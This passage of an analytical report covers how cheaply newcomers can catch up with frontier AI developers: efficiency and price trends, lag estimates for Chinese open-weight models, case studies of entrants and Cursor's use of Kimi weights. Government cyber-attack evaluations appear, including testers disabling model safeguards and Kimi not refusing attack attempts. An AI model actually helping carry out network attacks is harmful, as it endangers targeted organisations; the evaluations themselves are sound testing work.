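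Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the first idea in an experiment published through the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the six years, while newer recipes cut it only 3.7-fold. Using both cut it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in all, well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

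Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of it went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, and small experiments don't measure that benefit. They also suspect that carefully filtered text helps small models more than large ones, which can tolerate some low-quality text. The result is still fairly encouraging for newcomers, since all of these recipes and text collections are public.

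In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced, by training both at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the scale of training. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

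They also removed several later improvements to the Transformer together, and the savings from those improvements stayed about the same at every size they tried. When they extended the trends to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. Switching to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text contributed a further factor of 3.7. Counted in doublings, these two changes made up 88% of the total. For someone training a tiny model, all the progress in algorithms might come to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that cheaper hardware would have given over ten years.

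The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, or adjustable connections, so the 2023 figures come from extrapolating a trend across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out better data and the later stages of training. Ho finds the argument plausible but calls the extrapolation heroic.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, large developers have gained more from new algorithms than small ones have. Their reference point for small scale in 2023 is about $10^{22}$ operations, roughly a tenth of what GPT-3 took by Pilz and colleagues' estimate. A newcomer with $50 million can train well above that scale and would get the full benefit of the Transformer, though university researchers might not. A well-funded newcomer would be at a greater disadvantage if the leaders have since found methods that help only in training runs costing billions of dollars. It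 could not afford to use such methods, and it might not discover them either, since they might look unimpressive in small experiments.

The work also makes $g$ harder to choose, because measured efficiency growth depends on the design used for comparison. Suppose a developer switches to a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, and keeps training larger models. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A newcomer that already uses a Transformer already has the savings from switching to one. Past rates of improvement, even accurate ones, may therefore overstate how much cheaper training will get for a newcomer that waits.

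### The price of using a model

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The measure tracks the cheapest way to reach a score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

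Detailed measurements for the period since 2023 show that prices fell 7-fold to 10-fold a year on games and 16-fold to 19-fold a year on mathematics. Coarser evidence suggests a similar pace back to 2021. Prices fell fastest when a level of performance was new, by about 75-fold a year, and two years later they were falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that whoever reaches a level first can charge extra for it until competitors arrive.

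The cost of reaching a benchmark score here means the cost of running an existing model, not of training one. Luna can answer a question for a fraction of a cent because OpenAI has already paid to develop it. A newcomer that wanted a comparable model of its own would have to pay for that development or find a way around it. The figure of 13 therefore doesn't belong in the formula above, because it doesn't measure the yearly fall in the cost of catching up.

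Prices also change for reasons unrelated to technology. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the list price of its Luna model by 80%, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Fortune (2026) describes a price war among Chinese developers and reports that businesses' effective price for OpenAI's models fell 38% between the start of August and early September.

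Gundlach and co-authors tried to remove such effects in *The Price of Progress* (2025) by looking only at open models, to limit the influence of competition, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. This left a gain of about threefold a year. The estimate for training is also threefold, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that one figure is about training models and the other is about running them. Because they measure different things, their agreement does not make either more certain.

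How quickly prices fall also depends on which prices are tracked. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from 21,024 listed prices across the whole market, adjusted for each model's capability. The adjusted price per token, the small chunk of text by which developers charge, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a range from about 10% to 59%. That is a 1.7-fold fall, compared with Epoch AI's 13-fold. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that can do the job, as if every buyer switched as soon as a cheaper one appeared, while Zhu tracks the market as a whole. Epoch AI also counts the cost of a whole answer, which depends on how many tokens a model uses.

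Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not establish that it had fallen. The data on task prices covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's cheapest-price trend, too few to determine whether that trend is right. The average listed price per token rose slightly over the period, but buyers got more for their money because the models improved.

Falling prices help people who use AI, but they can make building it less attractive. Suppose an incumbent charges 30 cents for a certain kind of answer, and a newcomer takes a year to train a model that can match it. If prices fall 13-fold a year, that answer would then sell for about 2 cents. Customers might buy far more answers at that price, but they would have to buy 13 times as many to keep total spending the same. In the entry rule, $V$ can therefore fall along with $C$ for a newcomer that aims at an old capability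 level. Incumbents face the same problem if they don't improve their models. Epoch AI noted in its review of 2025 that free models running on a home computer trailed the frontier by a year or less, which would make it hard to keep earning money from a fixed level of capability for long.

### What the leaders do with the savings

Leading developers have used efficiency gains to train better models rather than to train last year's model for less, and they have raised their spending at the same time. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the frontier rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year.

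The latest spending figures are company totals that include more than training, so they show how fast the budgets behind frontier runs are growing but don't give the price of a single run. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. Frontier models have also become more expensive to run, by between 3-fold and 18-fold a year according to *The Price of Progress*.

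The money comes partly from customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, extrapolated from their most recent sales, at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Investors will presumably also lend more to companies growing this fast. A newcomer without a leading model has no comparable income unless it has another business, as Meituan and Xiaomi do.

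Falling costs can help every developer and still leave the leaders in front, because they have two effects at once. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets a better model for its money (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers: a large investor that wants to advance the frontier, a secondary company with a moderate budget, and an individual with very little money. All three want "Capability X", which appears once a model's performance passes a threshold.

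At first nobody can afford Capability X. After one round of efficiency gains, the large investor can. The secondary company and the individual also have better models than before, but these still lack Capability X. The secondary company reaches it after a second round and the individual after a third. By then, the large investor and the secondary company have both moved well beyond it, and the three have stayed in the same order throughout.

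The threshold matters commercially because, until the second round of improvements, only the large investor can sell anything that depends on Capability X. It may earn enough in that time to pay for a bigger lead. Pilz and colleagues add that even a slight lead can be worth a lot where customers only care who is best, as in stock trading or a lawsuit.

For simplicity, the example assumes that each developer's budget stays the same, that all developers benefit equally from better methods, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. In reality, the leaders have raised their budgets much faster than others, which widens the gap. They also discover many improvements first and have become less willing to publish them. In 2019 OpenAI explained in detail how it built GPT-2, but in 2023 it revealed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4. Developers can also use models they did not train,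 which mostly helps the followers. They can download a published model or, in the worst case, steal an unpublished one.

### Illustration: a newcomer with $50 million

Suppose a newcomer has $50 million for a training run and a frontier run costs $1 billion. The leader is spending 20 times as much, and if both use equally good methods, it also has 20 times the effective compute. The newcomer's budget never changes, and the leader's doubles every year. For a budget $B$, the time until the newcomer can afford today's frontier level follows from the cost formula:

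$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/B)}{\ln g} = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln g}.$$

The table works this out for the threefold and tenfold estimates of yearly efficiency gains, and for the two ends of Ho's range.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until $50 million buys today's frontier level | Cost of a frontier run by then | Leader's advantage in effective compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.3 | $20 billion | 400-fold |
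| 3-fold | 2.7 | $6.6 billion | 130-fold |
| 10-fold | 1.3 | $2.5 billion | 49-fold |
| 50-fold | 0.8 | $1.7 billion | 34-fold |

If efficiency improves threefold a year, the newcomer can train a model as good as today's best in about 2.7 years. By then, the cost of reaching that level will have fallen from $1 billion to $50 million, while the cost of a frontier run will have risen to $6.6 billion. The newcomer's effective compute will have grown 20-fold, but it will have gone from 20 times behind the leader to about 130 times behind. The gap will have grown because the leader's budget has grown, not because of better methods, which both developers have.

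Faster progress in methods lets the newcomer reach the old level sooner, which gives the leader less time to raise its spending. With tenfold progress, the newcomer needs only 1.3 years and ends up 49 times behind. However, the gap does not fall below its initial 20-fold in any row. If the leader had kept its budget at $1 billion, the gap would have stayed at 20-fold in every row. To hold it there against a leader that doubles its spending each year, the newcomer would have to double its own spending too, reaching about $330 million after 2.7 years.

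The leader does pull further ahead as the gap in compute grows, but users would notice a much smaller difference than a 130-fold gap suggests, because each further increase in compute improves a model less. Gundlach and colleagues found that a Transformer's avoidable error in predicting text is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.09. By that rule, a developer with 20 times its rival's effective compute makes about 24% less avoidable error, and one with 130 times makes about 36% less. However, the rule comes from very small models, and a modest difference in prediction can still determine whether a model manages a difficult task at all.

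The assumption that both sides have equally good methods probably favors the newcomer. If the leader's methods improve threefold a year but it keeps some of them secret, so that the newcomer's improve only twofold, the newcomer takes 4.3 years to reach the old level and is by then about 2,300 times behind the leader. It may also have to spend much of its $50 million on salaries, experiments and failed attempts rather than on one successful run. Cheaper chips would help the newcomer, although the leader can buy them too. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year on top of the threefold gain in methods, the time needed to reach the old level drops from 2.7 years to about 2.1.

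The doubling of the leader's budget is also an assumption. If the leader stopped training stronger models for 2.7 years, perhaps to work on safety, a newcomer with $50 million could catch up. If the leader keeps training stronger models, falling costs mainly increase the number of developers behind it. At a threefold yearly gain, in less than three years any company or government with $50 million will be able to train the equal of today's billion-dollar model. There could be dozens of them by then, but each would need another $6.6 billion, or some cheaper route, to compete at the frontier.

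## How far behind are the followers, and who has caught up?

A newcomer that kept its budget at $50 million and waited for training to get cheaper would reach today's frontier level in roughly one to four years. Real followers have been much faster because they also raise their budgets, adopt other developers' methods and learn from the leaders' models. In the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models performed about four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose weights are kept secret.

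Most measurements of the gap compare open models with closed ones, because the strongest open-weight models now come almost entirely from Chinese followers and anyone can test them. These comparisons leave out followers that keep the weights of their newest models private, such as Elon Musk's xAI and, since 2026, Meta.

### From test scores to months

To say that a follower is five months behind, somebody first has to put all models on one scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, each model gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty and one for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. In its usual form, the method predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

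$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ its sharpness. If $D$ is 150 and $a$ is 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 155 scores 73% and one at 145 scores 27%. Epoch AI chooses all these numbers together so that they fit the real scores as well as possible. A model doesn't need to have taken every test, and an easy test that every strong model passes has little effect on their ranking.

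Let $F(u)$ be the highest capability that any model had reached by date $u$, and let $s$ be the follower's capability at date $t$. The lag is the time since the frontier last stood no higher than $s$:

$$\text{lag} = t - \max\{u \le t : F(u) \le s\}.$$

The Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Its preliminary score of 155.5, calculated by scaling01, falls between those of two OpenAI models, the weaker GPT-5.3-Codex from February 5 and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro from March 5. The lag is 5.3 months measured from GPT-5.3-Codex, or 4.4 months from GPT-5.4 Pro.

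K3's score is itself uncertain, with a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2. Measured against the scores Epoch AI had published in May, K3 would be about seven months behind at the bottom of that range and about three months behind at the top.

### The main estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.3. It rounded the average to three months in its headline. The gap varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, while Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model for a while in 2024, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

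By May 2026 the estimate had risen to four months. This time Epoch AI averaged the lag of the best available open-weight model on each day from January 1 to May 28. To account for noise in the scores, it repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated the index. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

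That rule is generous, since a model can qualify while losing 19 times out of 20. When Epoch AI required the open model's best-guess score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap of eight points also fits the six-month lag better, because the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year and would take about seven months to rise eight points at that pace. The small rise from three months to four is weak evidence of a widening gap, because the earlier range already included four.

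Governments care especially about cyberattacks, where a lag gives defenders time to prepare. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of this lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released just under seven months before it.

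AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lower end has stronger support because there are more short tasks than simulated networks. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a cyber lag of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. It also reported a lag of about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. AISI used different tests, so the two results don't establish that the gap grew between July and October.

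The choice of index can matter more than any of this. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, scaling01 found K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Coding and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of that index, and K3 is good at both. It is much weaker at FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, where it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. If the trends of July 2026 continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on Epoch AI's.

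Some comparisons give the gap as a percentage instead of a time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the best Chinese models are within about 3% of their American rivals, the smallest gap on record. K3's score on Epoch AI's index was also about 3% below the 160 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but K3 was around five months behind. A percentage depends on where the scale starts, and when the leading models all score between 150 and 160, every gap between them looks small.

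### Why the real lag is probably longer

Developers can train a model to do well on the kinds of questions in a benchmark. This is easier when the questions are public, and followers seem to do it more than leaders. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, posted on an online forum, looked for this effect. For each benchmark, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing the same score. The most recent lags were four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are secret.

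Part of that difference may come from how people run the tests. To keep their questions private, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. But Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which it considers a reason to think its own estimate is too low.

A second bias comes from models that leaders use internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its limited release on April 7. If a leader tests a model internally for three months and a follower publishes as soon as training ends, a five-month gap between releases means the follower is eight months behind. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in the United States might add about a month. Epoch AI's index also omits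 models with too few public results, and Mythos Preview had no official score on it.

The lags given so far measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. A defender preparing for an attack, or a leader wondering how long its advantage will last, would rather know when followers will match today's best model. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 and extended each company's trend to that score. Moonshot would reach it about 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's release and Z.ai after 8.8, although either could take about a year. This lag is longer than the backward-looking one because the leader had just made an unusually large jump. In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, and AISI warned that its four-to-seven-month estimate did not show whether open models would repeat such a jump.

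If followers stay the same number of months behind, the gap in capability can still grow as the frontier speeds up. Among models without reasoning training, the frontier rose by 6 points a year, so a six-month lag meant a gap of 3 points. At the more recent rate of 14 points a year, the same lag means a gap of 7 points. Anthropic's models alone were improving by 25 points a year on scaling01's estimate, which includes Mythos Preview, and at that rate the gap would be 12.5 points.

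### Who entered and who left

The lags show how far behind the best follower was at any time, but not how it got that close. The five firms below began or restarted a serious attempt at frontier models after 2022. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates of the total operations in a training run.

| Firm | Start or return | Money | Training compute | Closest approach | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
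| xAI | March 2023 | $12 billion raised in 2024 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ (Grok 4) | Level with OpenAI's o3, July 2025 | 28 months |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Profits of its parent, a hedge fund | $4 \times 10^{24}$ (R1) | About four months behind, January 2025 | 18 months |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | Over $1 billion raised in early 2024 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ (Kimi K2.5) | Four to five months behind, July 2026 | 40 months |
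| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | $2 billion raised in 2025 | No estimate | No frontier model in its first year | n/a |
| Meta | June 2025 | $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI | No estimate for Muse Spark | About two months behind, April 2026 | 10 months |

xAI caught up by spending. Grok 4 took about 125 times as much compute as DeepSeek's R1, though Epoch AI labels the figure for Grok 4 speculative. On Epoch AI's index it scored 147.4, against 147.3 for o3, one of the best models of the time. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150, less than a month later. xAI had reached the frontier without gaining a lead that lasted.

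DeepSeek, by contrast, used little compute. It put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model underneath R1, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Moonshot also used little compute for a long time, and it improved gradually. Its Kimi K2 scored 135 on the index in July 2025, K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 and K3 scored about 155.5 in July 2026. The 40-month figure for Moonshot overstates how long it needed to become competitive, because CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had already judged its November 2025 model the most capable from China at the time.

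Meta is the clearest case of a firm that fell behind and came back. In 2024 its Llama 3.1 briefly matched the best closed model. In April 2025 its Llama 4 Maverick was nearly seven months behind the frontier, according to scores that Epoch AI published later that year. That summer Meta bought a stake in Scale AI, hired the company's chief executive and offered some researchers very large pay packages. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1, a level that other developers had first exceeded about two months earlier. Meta still had its data centres and advertising income, so its ten-month recovery is weak evidence of how fast a start-up could do the same.

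Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, where she was chief technology officer, had money and experienced people but did not quickly become a rival to the firms at the frontier. Its first product, released in October 2025, was a service that lets customers adapt other developers' open-weight models. This gave the company a way into the AI industry but put no pressure on the frontier firms.

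Three well-known start-ups left the race in 2024. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in a single round the year before, but Epoch AI roughly estimates that training its first model took $10^{24}$ operations, about a twentieth as many as GPT-4. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff. Amazon did much the same in June with Adept, which had raised about $400 million to build agents that operate software. In August Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, a maker of chatbots with invented personalities, and licensed its technology. Character.AI then stopped training large models from scratch and built on open ones instead.

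Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all survived in some form, but their leading researchers went to much richer companies. The three firms would need more than new investors to return to the race, unlike the invented firm Pike, which kept its researchers. Their exit did not necessarily reduce the number of competitors, though. Microsoft had relied mainly on OpenAI's models, but it began to train large models of its own after hiring Inflection's team.

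xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek all started between March and July 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's run at the top of the index as the longest on record. In the simplest model of a patent race, a follower gives up when it is a single day behind. These three started when the leader's advantage was about as large as it has ever been, and none of them could have expected to overtake OpenAI soon. They may have been betting that OpenAI would stumble, or that they could win a share of a market big enough for several firms.

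Five chosen firms can't show how often entry succeeds. Dozens of other developers have trained large language models since 2022 without coming near the frontier, and most were too obscure for anyone to record their failure.

### Did DeepSeek R1 reopen a race?

The race among the leading firms was still open when DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025, so R1 could not have reopened it. OpenAI had released the full version of its reasoning model o1 only the month before and had already announced the next one, o3. Google had launched a new generation of Gemini in December, and xAI was about to release Grok 3. R1 more plausibly reopened the contest between the United States and China, because it shook the belief of many people in Washington that limits on chip exports had secured the American lead. But American laboratories had hardly slowed down while China seemed far behind, because they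 were racing one another.

R1 did come close. It passed several of the scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had first reached 4.3 months earlier, and the forum analysis found that open models lagged least around that time. In a January 2025 newsletter that Epoch AI lists among its work on open models, Ege Erdil wrote that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. The May 2025 update of R1 scored within a point of o1 on Epoch AI's index, but by then o3 was more than four points higher.

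In a harsher official evaluation later in 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models, including R1, and found that they lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. This doesn't contradict Erdil on price, because OpenAI had released cheaper reasoning models since January and CAISI compared R1 with newer competitors.

There is some direct evidence, though it is thin, that DeepSeek's R1 led an incumbent to change its plans. A week after R1 came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He didn't identify the releases or suggest that OpenAI would cut any tests, and o3-mini, which followed on January 31, had been due around then anyway. Governments reacted mostly over privacy and security. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia banned it from government devices.

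R1 therefore came close to the frontier and may have made OpenAI hurry. It probably added some pressure, but it did not reopen the race, because the race was already running at full speed.

### Did Kimi K3?

K3 arrived in an even more crowded field, so again there was no settled race to reopen. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol seven days earlier, and Anthropic had launched Fable 5 thirty days before that. Two months after K3 arrived, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described the United States and China as still racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about them.

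Evaluators differed on how close K3 came to the leading models. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind those two and ahead of every Google model. From these results alone, one could reasonably have concluded that China had caught up.

The British and American governments tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks and got a different picture. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results for two tests. One was the 32-step network attack that AISI had used before. The other, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards taking control using each of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages.

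| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Overall score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that gave the model full power to run its own code (of 41) | not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was a clear advance on GLM-5.2, which CAISI had considered probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it was released. K3 even completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The gap was widest at the hardest level, where K3 never succeeded and the American models succeeded about half the time. This can happen when a capability appears only above some threshold, because a follower can then be a few months behind on average and still be unable to do the task that matters most.

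These results are preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone. The testers also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the American models from helping with attacks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal who can only use the public versions, the difference between K3 and the American models may be smaller than the table shows.

We lack evidence that any incumbent sped up or cut corners because of K3. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already out, so their release dates can't be a reaction to it. Anthropic's call for tighter export controls isn't evidence of this either. Seth (2026) reported the call in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* on the morning of July 16, the day Moonshot announced K3, and Anthropic's stated reason was that Chinese rivals in general were closing the gap through unauthorised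 distillation.

Within a week, Axios reported that K3 had revived earlier efforts in the Trump administration to ban advanced Chinese models, according to *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Chow described American AI policy as at a crossroads. A ban would protect the incumbents' US sales and might relieve some of the pressure on them. So K3 changed the political debate and may have changed government plans, but it did not reopen a race in the sense that matters for safety.

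### Could the lag now grow?

By late November 2026, Chinese developers were running into trouble. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. One of these people partly blamed American firms' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but new American chip rules could push the release into 2027.

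The rules close a gap in the export controls, which stopped Chinese firms from freely importing the best American chips but let them rent those chips in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (KIberblick, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing K3. Since November 19, anyone supplying American chips to a foreign data centre has needed a licence if the centre gives Chinese firms more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s. If each H100 performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, 750 of them would need more than seven months to train Kimi K2.5, and K3 is much larger.

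Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027 at the earliest. A slower schedule increases the lag even if each new model is as competitive on the day it comes out. Suppose Moonshot is five months behind at each release. The frontier advances between releases while Moonshot's best model stays the same, so with a release every six months the lag grows from 5 months to 11 and averages 8. With one release a year, it grows to 17 and averages 11. Other Chinese firms release models in between, so the lag of the best follower would grow by less.

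Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts a possible lag of up to nine months. Such forecasts rely on delays that anonymous insiders described when the rules were only days old. Chinese firms are also adapting. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models about three or four times as large.

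The delays suggest that part of the followers' speed comes from the leaders. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States by smuggling chips, distilling American models or using those models in their work. They argue that the current lag is a poor guide to what would happen if American firms slowed down, because some of that help would slow too.

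In early 2026 the followers were eight points behind. If the leaders had stopped there and the followers had continued to gain 14 points a year, they would have caught up in about seven months. If half of that pace had depended on new American models and chips, and the supply had ended, catching up would have taken nearly 14 months. Followers could also go faster than the leaders did, since they already know which approaches work. At 20 points a year, they would have caught up in less than five months.

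## What do open-weight releases give a newcomer?

Moonshot took nearly three years to produce Kimi K2.5, which American companies now use as a base for their own models. A newcomer that downloads its weights starts months rather than years behind the frontier, though it still needs chips, data and skill to improve on the model.

### What comes with the download?

A language model acquires most of its general knowledge in pre-training. Published weights contain that knowledge, so a newcomer can skip pre-training and its cost. Developers must also publish the network's design, because nobody could run the weights without it. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's launch announcement for the model, lists two of the company's own additions to the design, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. A competitor can copy such a design even if it trains new weights from scratch. According to Stanford HAI, a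 university institute for AI research, many Chinese laboratories started from both the weights and the design of Meta's Llama after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Further training can turn a general model into a competitive product. Cursor, an American start-up that makes a programming tool, did this with Kimi K2.5 in March 2026. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the steps. The company first compared possible base models, partly on how well each could predict the code in Cursor's own software. It chose Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion process each token. It then continued the pre-training on text that was mostly code. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried each programming task several times in a simulated Cursor session and the training strengthened whatever had led to good results.

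When Cursor's team trained its model with reinforcement learning, the model's best result out of several attempts improved along with its average. This suggests that it was learning to solve problems it had previously failed every time. The result is evidence against the view, held by some researchers, that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already find occasionally, which would mean that the base limits what anyone can build from it. The base still matters, though. In a side experiment with a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family, versions with more pre-training on code did better after identical reinforcement learning.

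*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same Kimi weights again in May for Composer 2.5, which ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Cursor, a small company, had come close to the frontier in programming without having a competitive general-purpose model.

### How much does a free base save?

Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the compute for Composer 2.5 at 85%, leaving 15% for the base.

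Epoch AI estimated that training Kimi K2.5 took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and rents for an assumed $2 an hour, that work would cost roughly $8 million.

| Model | Value of the free base | Cost of Cursor's own training | Share of compute from Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $8 million | $24 million | 25% |
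| Composer 2.5 | $8 million | $46 million | 15% |
| Larger successor, trained from scratch | none | $540 million | 0% (1.5% if Cursor had used it) |

The last row comes from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which announces a much larger model with ten times the total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* confirms that the larger model has no open-weight base. Kimi K2.5 would have saved Cursor very little at that scale. A newer and larger base such as Kimi K3 would have saved more. Still, the closer a newcomer wants to get to the frontier, the smaller the share of its costs that an older open-weight model covers.

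Robinson's fraction serves the interests of Cursor, which had not mentioned Kimi at the launch and confirmed its role only after users spotted it. The $8 million also understates what Cursor avoided spending, because Moonshot had paid for staff, experiments and earlier models before it could attempt that run. Cursor released Composer 2 about two months after Kimi K2.5 came out, and the time it saved may well have mattered more than the money.

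### What does a newcomer still have to supply?

Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. The strongest open models don't come with their training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the full training-data information required by the standard definition of open source. A newcomer can adjust such a model but can't repeat its original training with improvements.

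A newcomer that builds on an open-weight model also inherits behavior it may not want. Cognition, another American maker of programming tools, built its SWE-1.7 model on Kimi K2.7 in July 2026. Cognition (2026) reported that the Kimi model completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns, so the company had to train SWE-1.7 specifically to be more trustworthy.

Kimi K3 is free to download, but it is too big for an ordinary computer, and almost all the specialised chips that can run it come from American firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Training it further is even harder. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how Applied Compute, a company that sells this kind of training, had to redesign parts of its software to handle the model's nearly three trillion parameters.

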